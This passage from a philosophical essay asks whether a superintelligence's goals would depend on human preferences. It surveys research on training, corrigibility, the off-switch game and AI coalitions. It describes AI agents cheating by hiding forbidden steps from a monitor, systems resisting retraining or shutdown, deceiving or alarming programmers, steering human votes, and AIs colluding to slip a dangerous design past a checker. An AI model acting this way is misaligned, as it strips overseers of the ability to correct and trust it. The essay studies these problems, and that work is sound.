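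Even if Petersen is right, his conclusion only partly supports Independence. All superintelligences would reason the same way, whatever their makers wanted. But they would reason about what people want, so residents who wanted farmland instead of a lake could still get a different result.

### Dung's case that a superintelligence need not be moral

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung answers two other arguments for convergence. The first is that a system better than humans at all reasoning would also be better at moral reasoning, and would see that making paperclips isn't worthwhile. Dung grants that it might give the best answers to moral questions and write excellent papers on ethics, but says it might not care about morality. If all it wants is paperclips, changing its goal would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so it has no motive to change.

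A natural objection is that humans seem to revise their deepest goals after reflection. Dung offers two replies. The first is that humans' final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which people don't revise. The second is that humans and AI systems may differ, so that reflection can change human goals but not those of AI systems. The first reply seems strained, since people have given up food and even life for a cause. The second is more plausible, but it means that whether reflection can change an AI system's goals depends on how people build it.

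The other argument comes from metaethics, the study of what moral claims are. It has three premises: there are objective moral truths (moral realism), a superintelligence would know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it (internalism). If all three are true, a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism.

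Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. An internalist says that a professor of ethics who is completely unmoved by morality isn't really making moral judgements, only using the words. Likewise, if a machine remarked that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply that the remark wasn't sincere, which Dung observes "is not comforting".

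He also has evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect as much as possible of a reward its makers specify. Within limits, researchers can choose the reward and train a system to be very good at getting it. If they choose badly, the system can become very good at something pointless. For example, some systems trained to play video games moved in circles to collect points forever instead of playing the game properly.

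Dung leaves it open whether this extends to a superintelligence. Perhaps only some rewards can produce the ability to solve a wide range of real problems, in which case general intelligence would limit the goals a system could have. He is also unsure what would count as the final goal of a system trained in other ways. His evidence suggests that Petersen's exception deserves attention, since a game score is about as simple as a goal can be. But nobody has shown that pursuing such a simple goal would make a system generally intelligent.

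Dung's conclusion does not support the argument that human preferences no longer count. If a superintelligence could have good or bad goals, different ways of building one could lead to different goals. The builders' choices may then determine which goals it has, if they know how to produce the ones they want.

### What training can change in current models

There is now good evidence that people can deliberately change how AI models behave. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do this work. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that public tests can measure, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, revealing private information, and taking harmful actions to gain an advantage. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic, worked in parallel for up to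 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one processor, checked the model's score, and tried again.

The score measures how much of the gap to perfect behaviour the training closed:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model goes from 0.40 to 0.85 on a test with a perfect score of 1, it has closed 0.45 / 0.60, or 75%, of the gap. Each kind of behaviour had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. A method that closed 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of the gap on three tests would have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43.

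The agents were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a better-behaved model, use data from the tests, or keep a method that significantly lowered the small model's scores in general knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. They found improvements in all ten cases and, according to Anthropic, closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For deception they closed 85% on average, while methods proposed by six experienced safety researchers averaged 20%. The best human proposal came much closer to the agents' result. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

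The improvements also carried over to a test the agents had never seen, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the retrained models did better than the originals in almost every comparison. These results make it less likely that the models had only learned to pass particular tests. When the agents trained against one test instead of several, the improvement did not carry over.

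In another experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, directed the training of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its usual alignment training. Within 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap using roughly 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had already used an automated agent to reduce flattery, vulnerability to some tricks that make a model misbehave, and political bias. Chen and colleagues did not measure political bias.

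These results are strong evidence that an AI system's makers can influence its behaviour, but people can affect an outcome without being able to steer it. Suppose one training method produces a system that keeps the lake, another produces a system that drains it, and nobody knows which is which. The residents' choice of method decides what happens to the lake, but it has a 0.5 chance of surviving whichever outcome they want, so their preferences make no difference.

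Suppose some research gives them a 0.6 chance of identifying the right method. The lake then survives with probability 0.6 if they want to keep it and 0.4 if they want it drained, so their preference changes its chance of survival by 0.2. For line 5 to be false, then, people need only a better than even chance of pushing a system's goals in the intended direction, not complete control over them. People clearly have that chance with current models for the behaviour that Chen and colleagues measured.

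### From current models to a superintelligence

It is much less clear whether they will have it with a superintelligence. The experiment measured behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour for a while. A model may answer honestly because training gave it something like a preference for honesty, or because training rewarded honest answers to this kind of question. Models of these two kinds may behave differently in situations unlike any of the tests, and having decisive power would be such a situation. Nobody can test a system by giving it decisive power and then correct it if the test goes badly.

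Chen and colleagues also chose problems that are comparatively easy to check. They contrast these with tasks where people can't reliably judge an AI's work and may miss its errors. Aligning a system much more intelligent than its makers is likely to involve many tasks of the second kind. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) treats what to do once models become smarter than people as a separate question. Sonnet 5's success with a somewhat stronger model is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about what would happen with a much stronger one.

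Anthropic also notes that some failures may be too rare or too new for anyone to have written a test for them, and that the researchers did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. The second limit matters because a superintelligence would presumably go through a great deal of training after any early lesson in good behaviour. Good behaviour in one agent also does not guarantee good behaviour in a group. In a study Anthropic describes, teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

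A monitoring model found attempts at cheating in 39 of about 1,600 records (2.4%) of the automated researchers' work. In some cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and in others it hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. These cases were excluded. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to reveal it, but warns that this may not be true of future models. A low rate of rule-breaking may be tolerable in research that people can repeat, but it would be more worrying in a system that could make the result of a single action permanent.

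Even in the released Opus 4.8, 28% of the gap between the starting point and perfect behaviour remains. The figure measures progress from that starting point on ten kinds of behaviour, not the share of the model's goals that are bad. The remaining gap shows that a leading developer's full training process leaves a good deal of unwanted behaviour that existing tests can detect.

This evidence cannot settle whether *m* depends on *h*₀ for a superintelligence, because nobody has one to study. But training strongly affects every system that researchers have examined in this way, so dependence is the more reasonable starting assumption if people build a superintelligence by methods like today's. A defender of Independence has much more room to doubt how reliably people could give a superintelligence the goals they intend.

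### Why goals might become fixed

People can retrain current models when they find a fault. Bostrom argues that a sufficiently capable agent would usually have a reason to prevent this, whatever its goals, because it is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it keeps them. He calls this motive goal-content integrity.

Suppose a system values a drained lake at 10 and a full one at 0, and the residents propose to retrain it to reverse these values. By its present standard, keeping its goals will lead to a drained lake worth 10, while accepting the retraining will lead to a full lake worth 0. It would be satisfied with a full lake after the retraining, but this gives it no reason to agree now. The residents would be in the same position if the system offered to change them until they liked the lake drained.

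Petersen borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street about a woman named Hortense, who doesn't care about pain that will occur on a future Tuesday, though she minds it as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. To save a little money, she books an operation without proper anaesthetic for next Tuesday. She knows she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she might hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. An AI that expected its goals to change could have a similar reason to plot against its future self, or against the people who were going to change it.

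Bostrom mentions several cases in which an agent might change its goals instead of protecting them. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it enough to make deals. It might change its goals because others have preferences about them, or because it already wants to become, say, a compassionate agent. It might also drop part of a complicated goal that takes up more memory than it is worth. Humans often let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are. If Petersen is right that a complex goal has to be learned, a superintelligence might also be unsure of its values for some time, and so have no definite goal to protect.

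A system also needs the means to protect its goals. The small models that Chen and colleagues retrained had no way to resist. A system with decisive power could refuse retraining, and one with power between these extremes might be able to hide its goals by behaving well while people decided whether to retrain it. As systems gained this ability, good test results would become more important but would be weaker evidence of the systems' goals.

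The time before a system can protect its goals is therefore valuable. Suppose its goals have a serious fault, and each round of testing and retraining has a 0.5 chance of finding and removing the fault without causing another. After three rounds, the chance that the fault remains is 0.5³, or 0.125. If the system becomes able to protect its goals after the first round, the chance stays at 0.5 because humans can no longer correct the goals, even if they later discover the fault. But what they did in the first round keeps affecting the outcome for as long as the system lasts.

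The same motive would lead the system to protect good goals from accidents, later tampering and its own redesigns. It would also protect goals that people had chosen sincerely and later regretted. In the table at the start, residents who trained the system to keep lakes still have their lake after they come to want farmland. To avoid that, they would have had to give it a goal that depended on what people want at any given time.

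## Being able to override people and choosing not to

If a superintelligence's goal depended on people's current wishes, *m* would vary with *h*₁ (what people want and do once the system exists). Independence would then be false, however powerful the system was. This possibility is easy to overlook because being able to enforce preferences whatever humans want sounds like being set to act against what they want.

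### A power that nobody uses

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, imagined a man called Black who wants another man, Jones, to perform a certain action. Black doesn't want to reveal this unless he has to, so he waits until Jones is about to decide. If Jones is going to choose something else, Black will stop him with a threat, a potion or direct manipulation of his brain. Black can tell what Jones is going to choose from a sign such as a facial twitch that always precedes one of the two decisions. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, even though he couldn't have done otherwise. He added that a machine could take Black's place.

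Suppose one superintelligence wants to keep the residents' lake and would step in if they were about to vote to drain it, while a second would let any vote stand. If the residents vote to keep the lake, an observer sees the same campaign and the same result in both cases. But the residents have no say under the first system and a complete say under the second, because only the second would have let them drain the lake. A long record of not interfering is therefore weak evidence that people have a say, unless they have sometimes chosen things the system didn't want.

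*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes a common reply to Frankfurt's conclusion about responsibility, the "flicker of freedom", which is that Jones could still have produced the sign that would have made Black act. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* argues that stories like Frankfurt's shouldn't persuade anyone who starts from the commonsense view that responsibility requires being able to do otherwise. Line 5 of the argument doesn't depend on who is right, but the flicker does affect how much say the residents have. Under the first system they can't drain the lake, but they can force the system to intervene. If they care whether the lake survives by their own decision, they still have a small say over something that matters to them.

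Frankfurt also described a version of Jones who receives a threat and is so frightened that he forgets his earlier decision. Similarly, residents who know that the first system is watching might vote for the lake only because they think resistance is hopeless. The system's power would then affect their votes even if it never intervened.

### An AI that accepts correction

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, proposed a design much like the second system. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. Such a system would:

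- tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- not manipulate or deceive its programmers;
- repair safety measures such as off switches when they break, or at least report the fault;
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

A system could have decisive power and still do all of this. But most goals give a system a reason to avoid correction. Soares and colleagues studied this with a simple model in which an agent has one goal if nobody presses its shutdown button and another, which rewards shutting down, if somebody does. The right size for the reward is hard to find.

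Suppose that carrying on with its work is worth 10 points to the agent, and that the programmers have a 0.5 chance of pressing the button. For an effort that lowers the value of its work to 9, the agent can deceive them, which reduces the chance to 0.1, or alarm them, which raises it to 0.9. These figures are invented. The agent's expected score depends on the reward for shutting down:

| Agent's action | Reward 0 | Reward 10 | Reward 20 |
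|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the programmers alone | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Deceive them into not pressing | 8.1 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Alarm them into pressing | 0.9 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

With no reward, the agent deceives the programmers, and with a reward of 20 it alarms them, perhaps by deliberately doing something harmful. With a reward of 10 it does neither, because it gains nothing by steering towards either result. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that this balance is fragile. If the agent benefited even slightly from avoiding the button, perhaps because it could use the button's parts for something else, it would avoid the button even with the balanced reward.

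Soares and colleagues listed five requirements for a solution and knew of no proposal that met them all. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a proof that no single reward function can meet all five across a class of problems that includes some where the agent can tamper with its own reward. Corrigible systems may still be possible, because a system might not maximise a single reward, and the requirements may be too strict. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the rule that an agent must never cause a request to shut it down, because an agent perhaps should encourage such a request if its actions would lead to catastrophe. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to turn any goal into one that accepts updates.

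Corrigibility gives a say to whoever can correct the system. If a company controls the system, the residents have only as much say as the company allows. People with an off switch can stop what the system is doing, but to get it to do something else, they must also be able to change its goals.

### An AI that pursues what people would want on reflection

People often want things because of mistaken beliefs. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

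He proposed that a superintelligence should act on the volition of humankind as a whole. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act only where the resulting wishes agreed. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes this as what existing humans would want if they knew everything the AI knew and could consider all the arguments as fast as the AI could.

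Yudkowsky calls a volition more distant the harder it would be to explain to the person as they are now. Fred would agree about the box as soon as someone opened it, but a very distant volition might be incomprehensible to him. Yudkowsky wanted the case for doing something to weaken with distance much faster than the case for preventing something. If people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand, that is a poor reason to fill the world with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that already exists. When people's future wishes depend on decisions they haven't made yet, he wanted the system to wait and keep the options open.

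The two designs give different results when people make a mistake. Suppose the residents vote to drain the lake. They might wrongly believe it spreads disease, or might prefer farmland even after learning all the facts.

| System | Vote to keep the lake | Mistaken vote to drain it | Informed vote to drain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the lake kept and will intervene if necessary | kept | kept | kept |
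| Accepts correction | kept | drained | drained |
| Follows extrapolated volition | kept | kept | drained |

Of the three systems, Independence is true only of the first. In the third, the outcome depends on what people value, but they can't change it just by making a decision. Their votes and protests count only as evidence of what they would want on reflection. Even the vetoes Yudkowsky describes belong to people's extrapolated selves.

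Living people would also find it hard to check the extrapolation. If the system told a resident that she would want the lake drained after thinking about it for a thousand years, she couldn't tell whether that was true or the system just wanted the lake drained for its own reasons. Yudkowsky saw a version of this danger among humans. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, because people are too ready to interfere in one another's lives "for their own good". But he didn't think it would help Fred to have an all-powerful genie that granted a disastrous wish after he ignored its warnings. Letting living people veto what their extrapolated selves approve would protect them from errors in the extrapolation, though they would sometimes veto things they would have been glad of.

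### Why an AI might wait for a human decision

An AI that wants to benefit people may have a reason to let them overrule it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off. The human knows how good the plan would be for her.

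Suppose, using invented figures, that the robot estimates dredging the lake has a 0.6 chance of being worth 10 to the residents and a 0.4 chance of being worth −20.

- Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting for the residents' decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because they allow the plan only if it is good for them.

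Waiting is best because the human's decision gives the robot information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad.

If the robot is certain that dredging is worth 10, the advantage vanishes, since acting and waiting are both worth 10. If people also make mistakes, the advantage can reverse. Let *e* be the chance that they stop a good plan or allow a bad one. In the first example, waiting is then worth

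0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

which falls below 0 when *e* is more than about 0.43. The more confident the robot is that its plan is good, the fewer mistakes it takes to make waiting worse than acting.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if people never err | Error rate above which waiting is not best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
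| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

These thresholds assume that people are equally likely to make either mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people err mainly when little depends on the decision. But they accept that a robot shouldn't always defer, and give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't give the child an off switch, because a toddler couldn't be trusted to respond sensibly even if something went wrong with the driving.

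Adults might seem like toddlers to a superintelligence. It could learn what people want from many sources besides their decisions and judge the consequences of most plans far better than they could, so it would have less and less to learn from what they decide. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Designers could try to keep a system more uncertain than its evidence justifies, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful, a trade-off that *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also admit that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

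If the robot is both certain and correct, people lose their say but still get the 10 points. It is worse if the robot is certain and wrong. Carey mainly objects that the robot's uncertainty about people's preferences doesn't protect them if it represents those preferences incorrectly.

In one of his games, a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 points to a human, while a safe action is always worth 1. The human knows which value the risky action has, but the robot knows only the two possibilities. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so that the robot thinks the −50 is 54. A robot with this error expects at least 2 points from the risky action and takes it whatever the human says. This loses 50 points in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 points per game, while nobody can gain more than 2. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because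 the robot expects to do better by ignoring it.

Carey then adds a fixed rule that the robot must shut down when told to. The human can now ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else, which gives an average of 0.9. But if a faulty robot can avoid the situation where the rule applies, it does so, and the heavy loss returns.

Carey points out that the proof in *The Off-Switch Game*, which he doesn't dispute, assumes the robot's basic picture of human preferences is correct. But people need an off switch because something may have gone wrong. Soares and colleagues had made a similar point about an AI meant to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants would work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

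Carey recommends a small shutdown module whose code people can check thoroughly, in a system that has no incentive to remove or avoid it. A superintelligence with decisive power could probably get round the module if it wanted to, so the safeguard would depend almost entirely on the system having no such incentive. Carey's objection doesn't rule out a superintelligence deferring to people, but it shows that giving the system some uncertainty isn't enough to make deference likely.

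### Choices that an AI can predict and steer

A superintelligence that respects every vote might still decide how people vote. The forum post *Is "Control" of a Superintelligence Possible?* argues that human control would be an illusion, because a superintelligence would understand people better than they understand themselves and could lead them to choose whatever it wanted. On this view, creating it would be the last thing humans did as real agents.

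The argument conflates predicting a choice with steering it. If the system only predicts that the residents will vote to keep the lake, the lake survives because they vote for it. If they had been going to vote to drain it, the system would have predicted that, and the lake would have been drained. Suppose instead that the system prefers a drained lake and controls what the residents read before the vote. If some selection of true articles would lead them to choose draining, and the system always finds and uses it, *h*₁ is a result of *m*. Honouring the vote then gives the system its first choice, and line 5 is true even though the system has never overruled anybody.

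Several readers replied that a system could be able to manipulate people without wanting to. One imagined an AI that would turn itself into a paperclip maximiser if people asked it to, perhaps after asking them to confirm. Another said that the answer depends on how much slack the system's preferences have. A system with none would arrange for someone to sip water at 10:04:22 instead of 10:04:25 because this was very slightly better. A third suggested that a friendly system might deliberately limit its ability to predict people.

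The post's author still found it hard to see what it could mean to leave humans in control if the system could get them to ask for a universe of paperclips without coercing them. The difficulty is real, because a system that talks to people can't avoid influencing them. Even the order in which it lists the benefits and drawbacks of draining the lake may affect the vote, and the system may be able to predict how.

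However, a system can influence a vote without steering it. If it lists the costs first, and would have done so whichever result it wanted, the vote still depends on the residents. If it would have listed them last had it wanted the opposite result, it is using the order to get its way. This suggests that limiting the system's ability to predict how people will respond could help, since it can't choose its words for an effect it hasn't predicted.

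*Human Control* (2023) includes a related condition in a formal definition, which requires an agent to follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. The paper shows that such an agent preserves human autonomy. Building a system that meets the condition is harder. Soares and colleagues doubt that adding a penalty for manipulation would work, because a system that still had a reason to mislead people would look for methods the penalty didn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The residents might never discover the manipulation, because skilfully steered people may feel as free as anyone else.

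### Serving someone who cannot understand the options

Even a system that doesn't want to steer people may not be able to tell which option they would want it to choose when they can't understand the options. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer explores this problem through seven imaginary memoirs by humans whose purpose is to serve ants. He assumes the humans sincerely follow whatever goals the ants have somehow given them, and asks whether the results would be good by the ants' own standards.

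In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for their colonies and kill anteaters with spears. Ants have no concept of disease, so the humans never study it, and when the ants start dying, the humans carry on with their tasks. In the second, the humans can act more freely but want above all to defend ants from anteaters. They breed anteaters on huge farms and release them beside the colonies so they can enjoy killing them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

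The next three memoirs describe safer arrangements that waste most of the humans' ability. The humans understand the fungus that is killing the ants, but in the first memoir they act only in ways the ants have always relied on. In the second they may only give information, and they can tell ants where food is but can't explain infection. In the third they may take any action an ant would recognise, such as turning an infected ant away from the colony, but may not make an antifungal drug. Many colonies collapse in each case. An AI limited to actions that people can understand and approve might fail people in the same way.

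In the sixth memoir, the humans may do anything except change the ants' way of life. They fill the galaxy with laboratories that protect the anthills on Earth. The ants survive but can never live on other planets, even if they might have liked to. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences debates what ants would want if they understood as much as humans do, which is much like extrapolated volition. It has decided that some ants should travel near the speed of light to watch other colonies develop quickly. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant able to understand relativity would no longer be much like an ant.

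He suggests some ways people's situation might be better than the ants'. A superintelligence might not be so far beyond humans, who have language and could perhaps follow its explanations with enough effort and help. If there are objective moral truths, it might discover the right thing to do, although this might not be what people want. For example, he says it might turn out to be right to let humanity gradually die out and to fill the universe with a society of lizards.

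The ant comparison is most convincing for options that people can't conceive of. The residents know what a lake is, and most of them know whether they want one, so a superintelligence could follow their wishes about it without a council. For choices that no human could understand, people may have no preference. A superintelligence that tried to serve people might therefore leave them a real say over their own lives and still have to make many decisions by its own judgement.

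### Whether kind treatment is enough

One reader of the forum post wanted a friendly superintelligence to make the big decisions because it would make better ones than flawed officials, and he wouldn't be the one deciding in either case. He has a point, since most people have very little individual say over what governments do. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that people would nevertheless lose something important. He starts from AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that if humans were lucky, computers might keep them as pets.

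Sparrow relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people it affects, as they themselves judge those interests. Black therefore dominates Jones even if he never interferes, so Jones can be unfree on Pettit's account while being fully responsible on Frankfurt's.

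Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument in numbered steps. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. If so, they should not want anything to exist that has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
4. A friendly superintelligence would have that capacity.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

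The first step seems obvious, and the second follows from it if freedom means the absence of domination. Pettit gives the example of a horse whose rider gives it free rein. The horse goes where it likes, but only as long as the rider allows it. Someone who thinks freedom is just the absence of actual interference would reject the second step, and Sparrow suspects that many writers on friendly AI hold this view. The third step applies the definition of domination.

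Sparrow spends most of his effort defending the fourth step. One objection is that a friendly system would interfere only for people's benefit, but he answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Another is that it could first consult people and follow their wishes. Sparrow replies that listening isn't enough. He argues that citizens are free under a government only if they can check its power when its reasons don't convince them, and the ultimate check is overthrowing it, which people couldn't do to a superintelligence.

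A third objection is that a system might be certain never to turn against people because it would never want to. Sparrow says that people would still be at its mercy, since it could harm them if it did want to. He thinks they would keep their freedom only if its design made it unable to want this, and he doubts that anyone could build such a system or that it would be a genuine agent. He also uses Pettit's "eyeball test" of whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Humans would have a strong incentive to please a superintelligence, as dogs please their owners.

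Sparrow's argument doesn't depend on Independence. In his view, the system that honours every vote still dominates the residents, even though they have a complete say over the lake. His argument also conflicts with Relevance, because he assumes it matters to people whether they live under a power they can't resist.

Luck replies by putting God in place of the superintelligence. He borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne infers from these traits that God is also perfectly good. God's goodness would not prevent domination, since even a benevolent dictator dominates people. Humans couldn't overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. Luck also questions Sparrow's doubt about agency. God can't form immoral desires, but most people would still call God an agent. Similarly, a decent person may be unable to want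 to torture a child for fun. If Sparrow's reasoning is sound, people should want God not to exist. Anyone who wants God to exist must reject one of the premises, and Luck suggests rejecting the first.

Luck imagines two futures in which a friendly superintelligence helps humans build technologies that corrupt them, and they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In the first, the system can't act against human interests, and humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, the system stops them. Luck thinks the second future is better and concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while something remains able to stop them for the right reasons, which he calls optimal freedom. He also cites Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should have some power to dominate their children because removing it would deprive children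 of good care and intimacy, although he grants that adults are not vulnerable in the same way.

The comparison with God won't persuade people who don't want such a God to exist, and some of them may object for Sparrow's reasons. It also assumes that the ruler is good. Swinburne's God is good by nature, but people would have to build a superintelligence and could be wrong about whether it was good. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

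The two futures are more troubling for Sparrow. Ordinary laws can restrain one group of citizens without dominating them, because citizens can challenge the laws together. In Luck's example the citizens all agree on an atrocity, so a power they could check would not protect the aliens. But the example shows only that an uncontrollable power would sometimes do good. The same power would let a system with slightly wrong values stop humans from doing something harmless, and they would be just as unable to resist.

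## Several superintelligences and what humans could bargain with

The Power premise covers one superintelligence acting alone or several acting together, but several might not act together. Suppose one AI wants to drain the residents' lake, another wants the water to cool its computers, and neither can defeat the other. Each might offer the residents something for their help. Whether this gives the residents a say depends on how easily the two AIs could agree without them, and on the residents' leverage, meaning what they can give or withhold that a stronger party wants.

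### Whether AIs would cooperate and leave humans out

In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) listed reasons why he expected attempts to control powerful AI to fail. In the version on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, he imagines humanity sharing a world with 20 superintelligences that have different goals. He thinks they would naturally cooperate with each other but not with humanity, because humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

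A promise is useful only to someone who has reason to believe it, and an AI that could examine another AI's code might find out directly whether that AI would keep its word. In Yudkowsky's example, people ask one AI to check another AI's designs for tiny machines. The designer secretly wants as many staples as possible, and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify this commitment, it does better by approving a dangerous design than by reporting it. The designer could also hide in the design a new superintelligence, built to divide the universe between the two AIs, that only the checker would notice.

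This argument assumes that an AI can read another's code accurately enough. Yudkowsky allows that a probability estimate may be enough, but even that could be difficult. He stresses elsewhere in the list that nobody knows what GPT-3, an early language model, is thinking, because it consists of enormous arrays of numbers. A superintelligence might read such arrays far better than people can, but another superintelligence might disguise its goals or show a false copy of itself. The AIs must also be able to bind themselves, so that the designer doesn't rewrite its code and keep the whole universe once it has won.

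The argument also assumes that people have no other way to get reliable promises. People can't read the minds of foreign governments or companies, but they still trade with them because courts, reputations and the prospect of future business make promises credible. A trustworthy AI could also check the other AIs' promises for people, though people would first have to align at least one very capable system and know that they had succeeded.

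Trivedi and colleagues give a reason to doubt that very capable AIs would cooperate well. Developers usually train a system as if the world won't react to it, but people, institutions and other AIs adapt once it is in use. In one of their scenarios, three competing AI systems book restaurant tables in San Francisco. Each learns to make phantom bookings to get its own users more seats, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Every system does its task perfectly, yet fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get a meal.

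Trivedi and colleagues conclude that a superintelligence built this way is unlikely to be cooperative, but this contradicts Yudkowsky less directly than it seems to. By cooperation they mean the process by which a whole society reaches good arrangements and avoids bad ones. Two AIs that divided the world between them and left people with nothing would not be cooperating in this sense. Their paper also cites research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating explicitly, which benefits sellers and harms their customers. The paper's extreme case is a system that can predict everything except how others will respond to it, so it lacks the ability Yudkowsky's argument requires.

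Even if AIs failed to cooperate, people wouldn't necessarily have a say. The diners in San Francisco gain nothing from the rivalry between the booking systems. People benefit from a rivalry only if they have something one side wants.

### What a coalition would have to offer humans

A branch of game theory studies how much each member of a group can expect from an agreement. As an invented example, suppose two AIs and humanity can secure the following amounts of something all three value.

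| Who works together | What they can secure |
|---|---|
| Humans alone | 0 |
| Either AI alone | 40 |
| One AI and humans | 45 |
| Both AIs | 100 |
| Both AIs and humans | 105 |

The core is the set of divisions of the 105 that no group can improve on by itself. The two AIs can get 100 without humans, so they will reject any division that gives them less than 100 in total, which leaves humans with at most 5. The core also includes the division in which each AI takes 52.5 and humans get nothing, because humans and one AI could secure only 45 between them. The humans' share in the core can therefore be anything from 0 to 5.

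If humans add nothing, the two AIs can secure without them the same 100 that all three could secure together, so *h* must be 0. More generally, no party can get more in the core than it adds to what the others could secure by themselves.

Rivalry between the AIs affects how much humans get of the 5 they add. Suppose the AIs can't trust each other, so together they secure only the 80 they would have had separately. Humans can still add 5, but only once, so the total for all three is 85. If one AI tried to keep more than 40, the other AI and the humans could leave it out and share 45. The only division in the core is then 40 for each AI and 5 for humans. Humans receive everything they add because the two AIs compete for it, but they still can't get more than that.

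Humans could do much better if a small amount of extra force decided who won. Suppose that whoever commands more than half of the military force takes a prize worth 100, and that the two AIs have 48% and 47% and humans have 5%. Any two of the three can then beat the third, so humans are as useful an ally as either AI. No division of the prize is stable (in game theory, the core is empty), because some pair can always do better by making a different deal. If the AIs agree to take 50 each, humans can offer one of them 60 and keep 40, and the AI left out can then make humans a better offer. The result depends on who can make a lasting agreement. If the AIs can bind themselves to each other and humans can't take part, humans may get nothing, as Yudkowsky expects. Humans also get nothing if one AI's share of the force rises above 50%, since it then needs no allies.

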